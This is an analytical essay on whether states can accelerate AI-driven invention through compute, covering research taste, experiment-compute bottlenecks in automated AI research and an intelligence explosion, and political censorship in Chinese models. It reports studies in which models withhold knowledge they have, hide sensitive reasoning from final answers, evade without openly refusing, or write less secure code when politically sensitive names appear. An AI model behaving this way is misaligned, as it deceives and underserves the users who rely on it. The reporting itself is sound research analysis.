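Anthropic has argued that research taste may not matter much. In its account, ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI can already do most of that work, so progress depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast.

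Its weak-to-strong experiment supports this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that a team of Claude agents did far better than two human researchers, even though the two people had already used their taste to narrow the field and spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier research. An optimiser contest earlier in 2026 also supports this. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. One of them ran on GPT-5.5, which came near the bottom of the August table after about a day of work without the internet.

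But people chose the research direction in each case, and that choice determines how much the trials are worth. Anthropic's agents raised a score that its researchers had designed, but the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If 10,000 trials improve a number that turns out not to matter, they are worth almost nothing, and running another 10,000 will not change that.

A state that lacks research taste could explore every plausible direction at once. If there are ten and only one leads anywhere, pursuing them all takes ten times as much computing power as pursuing only the right one, and the state may have that much. This approach can work unless nobody has thought of the useful direction, or it takes years to tell success from failure.

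Public evidence that more trials mean more discoveries is mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) compares rates of discovery before and after AI began to contribute. By August 2026, people and AI systems were finding flaws in software much faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. METR saw no dramatic change in how fast they found better solutions to optimisation problems, even though a computer can usually score those solutions automatically. But METR counted only public discoveries, and the Navier–Stokes proof came a month later.

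Anthropic's more cautious claim is harder to dismiss. If setting the direction takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI learns to do everything else, each researcher could direct twenty times as many projects. A few hundred good people could then direct work that once took several thousand, so a government would not need a large scientific profession to supply research taste. An autocracy might well be able to find or hire a few hundred such people.

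Very few words can also be enough to direct research agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, published in October 2026, describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. It reports that the kind of research they did shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low.

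If a sentence or two can steer that much work, automation makes good taste more valuable and bad taste more wasteful. A human research group that pursues a hopeless idea wastes a few years of its own time, but a director who sends 10,000 agents after the same idea wastes the whole budget, unless somebody elsewhere has the money to pursue a different one. The country with more good directors would also keep its advantage, since in this example each is worth twenty directors from before automation.

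### Whether models will learn it

Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another ability AI lacks at first and then acquires. Models once struggled to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, but later learned to do both.

People learn research taste slowly. *My research process*, a guide for AI researchers, compares learning it to training a neural network with too little data. An experiment may give an answer within hours or days, but finding out whether a whole research idea was good can take months, so even a busy scientist sees few complete examples. A model, by contrast, can learn from thousands of other people's projects at once.

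*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from published AI papers had worked better. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas and given a tool for finding related papers. The paper reports that it chose correctly on 77 percent of 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4 percent and easily beat 25 human experts. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without the special training, did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, which suggests that this kind of training need not take much compute.

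In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai went further (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). They defined a paper's impact as the total number of citations it was expected to receive, and measured a model's judgement by how often it picked the paper with more impact from a pair in the same field and period. They built about 720,000 such pairs from 2.1 million papers and rewarded a model for choosing correctly. With this training, a Chinese model with 30 billion parameters improved from 70 to 83 percent accuracy, slightly above the much larger GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers published the year after its training data ended. The team then used this model to train a second one to propose ideas, and the evaluators they used preferred the second model's proposals to those it had made before training.

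Citations are a questionable measure of research taste. Papers are cited for fashion and fame as well as merit, and the abstract of a finished paper often includes the result, which nobody knows when choosing an experiment. A model trained on citations also learns to overlook what the papers' writers overlooked, so one trained on Soviet biology after 1948 would have learned to avoid genetics.

Choosing between two ideas is also easier than having a third that is better than both. One PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The lack of new methods in Prime Intellect's contest fits this argument. The recent disproof of Erdős's conjecture fits it less well, because an AI system found it with tools that specialists had not thought to use. But in mathematics,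 a proof soon settles whether a strange idea was good. Models may acquire taste much sooner in fields where they can get such answers quickly.

Some evidence suggests that inference compute can improve taste directly. On *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 48 percent when it thought briefly and 60 percent when it thought for as long as it could. Of the five models tested in this way, only Fable 5 improved consistently. Baig and colleagues had too few pairs for a precise estimate, but if later models show the same pattern, states will be able to buy some taste with computing power.

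All these results come from models released by late summer 2026, and Owen and Bye expect fast improvement. In the evidence so far, models judge ideas better after training on past results and handle experiments better with each generation, but they still choose poorly when a project has no score to guide them. Taste is therefore scarce for now, but there is little reason to expect it to stay scarce for decades.

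### Whose taste it would be

If taste stays human, open societies keep an advantage only if the people who have it live and work there. There are some good reasons to think they will. People acquire taste by seeing many projects succeed and fail, and they see more failures where colleagues can admit them. Arguing with a colleague can also reveal that someone misread a proposal or overlooked an earlier study, as it did for some of the *TASTE* judges. Such arguments are easier when neither person fears contradicting a superior.

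Work from Chinese laboratories is evidence that good research taste is not confined to open societies. The team that trained models to predict citations works mainly at Fudan and other Chinese institutions, and it chose a problem that laboratories everywhere would like to solve. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed every OpenAI model in Prime Intellect's contest, although one cannot tell from the result how much it had learned from American models. DeepSeek's inventions in language model design are further evidence. The Communist Party has no position to defend on these technical subjects, so researchers in China can probably criticise one another's ideas about optimisers as freely as researchers in California do.

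Taste in choosing large goals may differ more between countries. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues in 2025 that China's AI companies were very focused on applications and did not think much about self-improving AI. Chow reports that Chinese developers are now pursuing it, which suggests that such preferences can change within a year or so, perhaps because the Americans had shown them what to pursue.

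If models learn research taste, a state can get it by acquiring the model, and would not need to tolerate dissent or wait for a generation of scientists to gain experience. Much of the material for training such a model is public, because scientists openly publish their papers and citations. Private records of failed experiments may be more valuable, since journals seldom publish failures. The companies that run the most experiments hold most of these records.

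Those companies may not share what they build with it. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected AI companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Their most common reason was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Another was that compute is limited and may be worth more inside the company. One researcher said $100,000 of it might replace $1 million in salaries. In an early case of this, Anthropic sells Fable 5 but limits some of its ability to do research. If companies hold such models back, a democracy without a leading AI company of its own would depend on the same few suppliers as an autocracy, and its free institutions would not be enough to get it access.

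## Whether experiments stay the limit

Even researchers who are good at choosing ideas have to test them. In AI research, this usually means training one model with the new idea and another without it, then comparing them. Both runs need chips, and faster thinking by researchers doesn't speed up the chips. If experiments limit progress, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

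### What the chips are doing

The training run that produces a released model is the last of many. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, data that models generate for training other models, basic research, and unreleased models.

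Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern in the compute spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took about 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the family of models it belongs to lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent.

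These are shares of spending. The shares of calculations performed may differ, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Two more recent figures from Epoch AI do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

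### Why small models mislead

Researchers keep costs down by testing ideas on small models first. Suppose a final training run costs $100 million and a test at a thousandth of that scale costs $100,000. Testing 1,000 ideas then costs $100 million. Testing the best 100 at a hundredth of full scale costs another $100 million, and so does testing the best ten at a tenth. In total, the experiments cost three times as much as the final run. But if results from the smallest models are misleading, the laboratory has to test all 1,000 ideas at a hundredth of full scale, and that step alone costs $1 billion.

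Some good ideas fail in small models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, probably because ratings can only reinforce good answers that a model already gives sometimes.

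The Transformer is a more important example. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that it brings large gains when training compute is high but relatively small ones when it is low. A laboratory that tested it only on very small models might have thought it hardly worth adopting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make the early stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over three years, this compounds to about 3.4 times and 16 times.

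Small tests can also make an idea look too good, as happened in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

### A formula for the ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines how far extra researchers could speed up AI progress if experimental compute stayed fixed. It uses a standard formula from economics:

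*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is experimental compute, and *L* is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and automated researchers do. Each is a multiple of its level today, so all three start at 1. The weight *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5 to weight them equally. The parameter *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*), so it is below one when *ρ* is below zero.

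Davidson works through the case where *ρ* is −0.2 and *K* stays at 1. With ten times the labour, *L*^*ρ* is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives about 2.8 times today's speed. A hundred times the labour gives about 6 times today's speed. As labour grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 0.5^−5, so progress could never be more than 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers the laboratory ran.

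The ceiling changes enormously with *ρ*:

| *ρ* | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that an acceleration driven by software alone would have a low ceiling. They cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. At that value, they wrote, the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved even tenfold. They used manufacturing only as an example because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Other economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research.

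The early stages of automation will do little to settle this. With ten times the labour, ceilings of 6 and 1,024 give speeds of 2.4 and 3.0, and nobody can yet measure the pace of AI progress well enough to tell these apart. Even if Cotra's guess of a tenfold gain in productivity at Anthropic were exact, it would not rule out most of the possibilities in the table.

### What the ceiling means for a state

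The ceiling of 32 assumes that *K* stays at 1. In general, for any *ρ* below zero, it is

*α*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*,

so it rises in proportion to experimental compute. A state with three times the experimental compute has a ceiling of 96.

There could be enough automated researchers for this to matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so labour might rise 10,000-fold. With *ρ* at −0.2, that would make progress about 15 times as fast. Adding unlimited further researchers would raise this to only 32 times, while tripling experimental compute instead would raise it to 39 times.

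In this model, cheap machine labour makes experimental compute more valuable, because a state with more researchers gains more from extra chips. At today's balance of labour and compute, one percent more experimental compute speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. With 10,000 times the labour, the same increase speeds it up by about 0.86 percent.

If experiments are the limit, a state can't make up for a shortage of chips by writing better software or running more copies of a clever model. It can still speed up progress by buying more chips and running more experiments on them, so this limit doesn't refute the claim that compute buys invention.

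More compute increases progress in this formula even if experiments are not the limit, because automated researchers also run on chips. A state that doubles all its compute can double both *K* and *L*, which doubles *Y* whatever the value of *ρ*. The parallelisation penalty reduces the gain to a factor of about 1.4 if the exponent is 0.51. The value of *ρ* therefore matters most to states that are short of chips.

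The formula does not include research taste, so it assumes that the laboratory never runs out of experiments worth running. It also covers only AI research and leaves out physical experiments.

### What companies did when chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace people, but the ratio should hardly have changed if they need the two in fixed proportions.

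Their equation expresses this as

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is 2, a one percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about two percent more compute per employee.

The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. In that case, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, and there would be no ceiling.

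Whitfill and Wu then made one change. A bigger frontier model may need bigger experiments, so they replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute.

Here *x* measures how well small models stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were completely reliable, *x* would be 1,000. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the margin of error easily includes zero. If *σ* were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, and ten times the researchers with the same number of near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing extra.

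The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies bought far more of the cheaper calculations per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for people. But training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments and did not switch to using more people, which suggests that people could not replace the experiments.

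Whitfill and Wu's data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They counted all employees because they could not separate researchers from other staff, and filled gaps in the wage data from sources such as job advertisements. They also guessed which chips each company was using.

The figure for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year went to something other than final training runs, though the press report may have counted some experiments as training. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

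This assumption affects the second result most. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second version is supposed to study. The equation also uses training compute to help explain research compute, which is just training compute divided by three. An elasticity near zero is therefore less surprising than it looks.

The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line between substitutes and complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

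If the second version is right, it also matters how a state divides its extra chips. Suppose it triples its compute and splits the new chips between experiments and training in the same proportion as before. Its frontier models get three times the training compute, but it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, so its algorithms improve no faster. Its models get better only because they are bigger. To find better algorithms faster, it would have to put a larger share of the new chips into experiments or limit the size of its largest models.

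### Whether the limit is as tight as it looks

The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 mostly named the time experiments take as the main limit. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers expected AI progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast in this scenario, but were very uncertain. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

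Those answers are compatible with almost any ceiling. If the formula gives labour and compute equal weight, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a *ρ* of about −1 and a ceiling of 2. A twentyfold speed-up implies a *ρ* of about −0.07 and a ceiling of about 20,000. These figures are rough because the formula holds compute fixed and the scenario did not.

Much of the disagreement was about how far small experiments could replace large ones. The most pessimistic researcher thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by only 5 percent, while the most optimistic expected them to go ten times as fast. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and interviewed them before AI agents could do much research.

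Davidson argues that the history of AI is evidence against experiments tightly limiting progress. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year for training runs and about 3.3 times for the stock of chips. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run falls by roughly a quarter each year. Davidson argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it has not.

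This is good evidence against the strictest version of the limit, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could keep making progress without more compute. The leading companies bought a growing share of the world's chips, so each may have been able to run as many of these experiments as before, even as the number the world could run fell. Compute also grew throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have been possible only because of that growth, as with the Transformer.

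Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the same chips can run nine times as many experiments on such models after two years. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so experiments could keep speeding up without new hardware. *K* in the formula would then rise even if the state bought no chips.

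But the saving disappears if the laboratory always experiments near the frontier. Better algorithms let it get more out of both its experiments and its final runs. If it uses the gain to build a more capable model, its experiments must become more ambitious too, and it can run no more of them than before. A laboratory that keeps its models at a fixed level of ability can run more experiments. It can make those models steadily cheaper, which is useful to a state that wants many automated researchers but less so to one that wants the most capable model.

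Davidson also expects better researchers to get more out of each experiment. The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but automated researchers might become cleverer as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best. Such researchers could stop hopeless runs early and avoid experiments that answer the wrong question. One of the five people interviewed doubted that near-perfect experiment design would be much better than what competent researchers already do, and added that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. But there is some waste to remove, such as the near-identical runs in Epoch AI's experiment.

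Some improvements need few large experiments. Researchers can write better instructions and tools for an existing model, or train specialised versions of it, with a small fraction of the compute used to build it. Davidson argues that a laboratory with plenty of labour and few chips would shift its effort to such work. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms similarly invent, over the long run, production methods that suit whatever they have most of, which may explain why long-run estimates of *ρ* are closer to zero. Factories take years to make such changes, but automated researchers might reorganise their work within weeks. It is unclear how far a laboratory could get before it needed a new, larger model.

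Factory data are also a poor guide to such large changes. According to Davidson, studies of *ρ* often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI might change it ten-thousandfold. This weakens confidence in any particular ceiling, including Davidson's own. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year without more hardware.

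### Newer evidence, and a better test

The opposite extreme is a model in which researchers make no difference. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute and how hard new ideas have become to find. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply slower growth after about 2028, they predicted that AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.

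They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, and events since then count against it. When they built the model, the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several months by mid-2028. If compute alone had caused the acceleration, the growth rate of compute would also have had to more than double. METR rejected faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic, and AI labour probably contributed there alongside any extra compute for experiments.

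The limit could still fall anywhere in a wide range. Chan and colleagues called the evidence mixed in a September 2026 review. They read the little data available as suggesting that software alone could not produce an explosive acceleration if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may learn to predict more.

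Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies measure the limit directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would show whether a company is short of people or of chips now, but little about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 1.33 times as fast if the ceiling were twice the current speed, and 1.41 times as fast if there were no ceiling, and no manager could reliably tell the difference. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 2 times as fast with that ceiling and 10 times as fast without one. No company could hire that many people for a trial, but Cunningham and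 colleagues point out that it could use AI labour instead. It could give some teams a hundred times as many automated researchers as others, with the same chips for experiments. If those teams progressed only twice as fast, a country short of chips could expect little from better software until it got more chips.

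## Political limits on what AI may say and study

A government can also hold back its own research for political reasons, however many chips it owns. People often call this censorship, a word that can cover three kinds of limit. An output limit restricts what a public chatbot may say. A research limit restricts what a scientist or an automated researcher may investigate. A reporting limit restricts which findings can reach the ruler or contradict official policy.

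A state can impose any of these limits without the others. Stopping a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests doesn't stop a laboratory from studying superconductors. The Soviet ban on genetics was a research limit. Stalin's suppression of the 1937 Soviet census was a reporting limit, because the statisticians had been free to count. They carried out the census on the government's orders and counted several million fewer people than Stalin had claimed. He suppressed the results and had the organisers arrested.

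The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox*, an opinion essay, argues that China gives its scientists "segmented freedom", meaning that they have autonomy in technical subjects but must obey in everything else. It argues that this probably can't last, because people who learn to obey in politics become timid in the laboratory too. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps. The state makes its AI models avoid certain subjects. Researchers use those models, or others built from them. The restrictions make the models worse at research, either because the research touches a forbidden subject or because the avoidance spreads to unrelated work. The state loses research that it needed.

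### What China's rules cover

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it and correct the model, for instance by training it further. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment.

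Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore do not restrict what a drug company or weapons laboratory lets its internal model discuss. Other laws still apply, including the criminal law on subversion.

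The exemption is less helpful to scientists who don't run their own model. Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service, so a university that rents a commercial model will probably get the version built for the public.

A national standard turns the measures' general duties into tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks, eight of them under socialist core values. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing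 to discuss China at all. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, says a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions, which the companies most likely write themselves.

This standard, too, covers only public services, but parts of it could affect research models indirectly. Providers may not use training data from any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and they have to filter the rest. If a company builds its chatbot and its research model on the same base, the research model will have the same gaps. The standard also calls for providers to make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This suits a medical chatbot but could hinder an automated researcher, which is supposed to discover where the mainstream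 is wrong.

Enforcement in China tightened in 2026 because of labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. The campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. ByteDance (Doubao), Alibaba (Qwen) and other chatbot developers also tightened their review of training data.

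The newer rules also mostly concern public products. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says the December 2025 draft rules on AI companions left out companies' internal use. Ethics rules issued in March 2026 may reach further. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* says they require that organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks set up ethics committees, and that some high-risk work go to expert review. Western universities have similar committees for medical research, but a government could also use such committees to block politically awkward projects.

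### What the models avoid

In tests, many Chinese models avoid political subjects. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, each of the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while none of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology was probably not the main cause.

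False answers may do more damage to research than refusals, because the user may not notice that they are false. One Chinese model's answer to Pan and Xu described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models more precisely. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Moonshot AI's Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

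| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused about 60 percent of requests to help organise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors worried more about organisation than about criticism. But the models still refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

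Liu and colleagues argue that this has a downside for the ruler, because public criticism can reveal corrupt officials and failing policies. A chatbot that refuses to help write a complaint leaves both the government and the public less informed.

The models often have the knowledge they withhold. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four always complied, and they correctly recognised mere criticism 95 percent of the time. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found that sensitive keywords often appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not in its final answer.

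Models also differ widely. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. But counting refusals can miss some avoidance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 23 percent of the Chinese-language answers avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English.

CEIAS tested whether political training affects answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics such as human rights, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Across the ten worst topics, the average share of such answers for all four models rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin, the language most Chinese researchers work in. The models did not switch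 to official positions on geography or most economic and technological topics. The results are approximate, because another AI model scored the answers, CEIAS asked each question only once, and the service that supplied the models may have added its own instructions.

### Whether the avoidance spreads to other work

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that politically sensitive details in a prompt can make a model's code less secure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added irrelevant details, such as that the code was for a company in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, and had a language model grade the security of the code. It ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's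 app could not have affected the results.

When requests included no added details, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable to attack. When requests said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent were. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43 percent, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 percent. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

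Chance could explain some of the Tibet result. If the 250 answers for each combination were independent, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and one or two of the 121 combinations would look at least that much worse by chance. But CrowdStrike also found significant effects for Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and chance is no more likely to produce such effects for politically sensitive names than for others.

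CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these names with bad things, which made its behaviour worse in general whenever they appeared. Alternatively, web pages about small campaign groups may contain more amateur code, which the model then imitates, or the grading model may have graded code more harshly when it mentioned these groups.

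A chip designer in Shanghai has no reason to mention Falun Gong, but an engineer building a power station in Tibet has to mention Tibet and might get worse code from an AI model as a result.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. One Chinese model's code had 130 percent more vulnerabilities when the user appeared to work for the American government, two others showed smaller increases, and Kimi K2.5 showed no change. Booz Allen is an American defence contractor with an interest in such findings. Its report scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because the models refused so many. The report also says that the Chinese models always refused tasks directed against China, but its chart gives average refusal rates of 80 percent or less.

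Even if the findings are right, giving a foreign government worse service would not hold back Chinese research. The result for Kimi is more useful here because it shows that heavy political training does not always damage programming. The same version of Kimi switched to official positions more often than any other model in CEIAS's English test, but its code did not get worse.

Removing a model's political training is a more direct test of whether that training harms reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes retraining DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The new versions refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability. If political training had badly damaged the model's reasoning, retraining might have noticeably improved it, although retraining may not undo all the damage. The original model did have trouble with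 questions that were only partly sensitive, and could stop reasoning step by step when it reached the sensitive part.

Chinese systems are also excellent at mathematics. AFP reported in July 2026 that Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. By NDTV's count, only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores. Any political training these systems had did not stop them from solving very hard problems. But Olympiad problems have known answers and no political content, and the scores don't show how the systems would have done without such training.

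### Which research a state would lose

Political limits should harm chip design least, because nothing about a circuit's layout embarrasses a government. Political trouble is more likely when an automated researcher concludes that a manufacturing process the leadership has promoted will never be economical. If nobody reports this conclusion to the leadership, the state may spend billions on an uneconomical factory, even though its engineers do good work.

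Epidemiology is a more mixed case. In 2020, Chinese companies had coronavirus vaccines in late-stage trials within months of the outbreak. But that April, CNN reported that Chinese universities had posted notices requiring central approval for papers on the virus's origin. An automated researcher under the same rules could design a vaccine but might not be free to investigate how the epidemic started, even though knowing that could help prevent the next one. Early warnings can also fail to get through. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease.

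In economics, a state may withhold the data. In August 2023, China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3 percent, and resumed months later with a different method. Government economists presumably still had the old figures, but outsiders who might have caught their mistakes did not. Such limits would hardly affect the design of an auction or a delivery network, but they could badly harm research on whether the state's own technology subsidies work, and so harm later decisions about what to invent.

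Military planners can study almost anything in secret, so the main danger for them is limits on what may be reported. Simulating more battles would not help a commander who overrules unwelcome results. The Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya described a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942 in which two Japanese aircraft carriers were ruled sunk after dice were rolled. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki overruled the result and reduced the damage. Japan lost four carriers in the battle.

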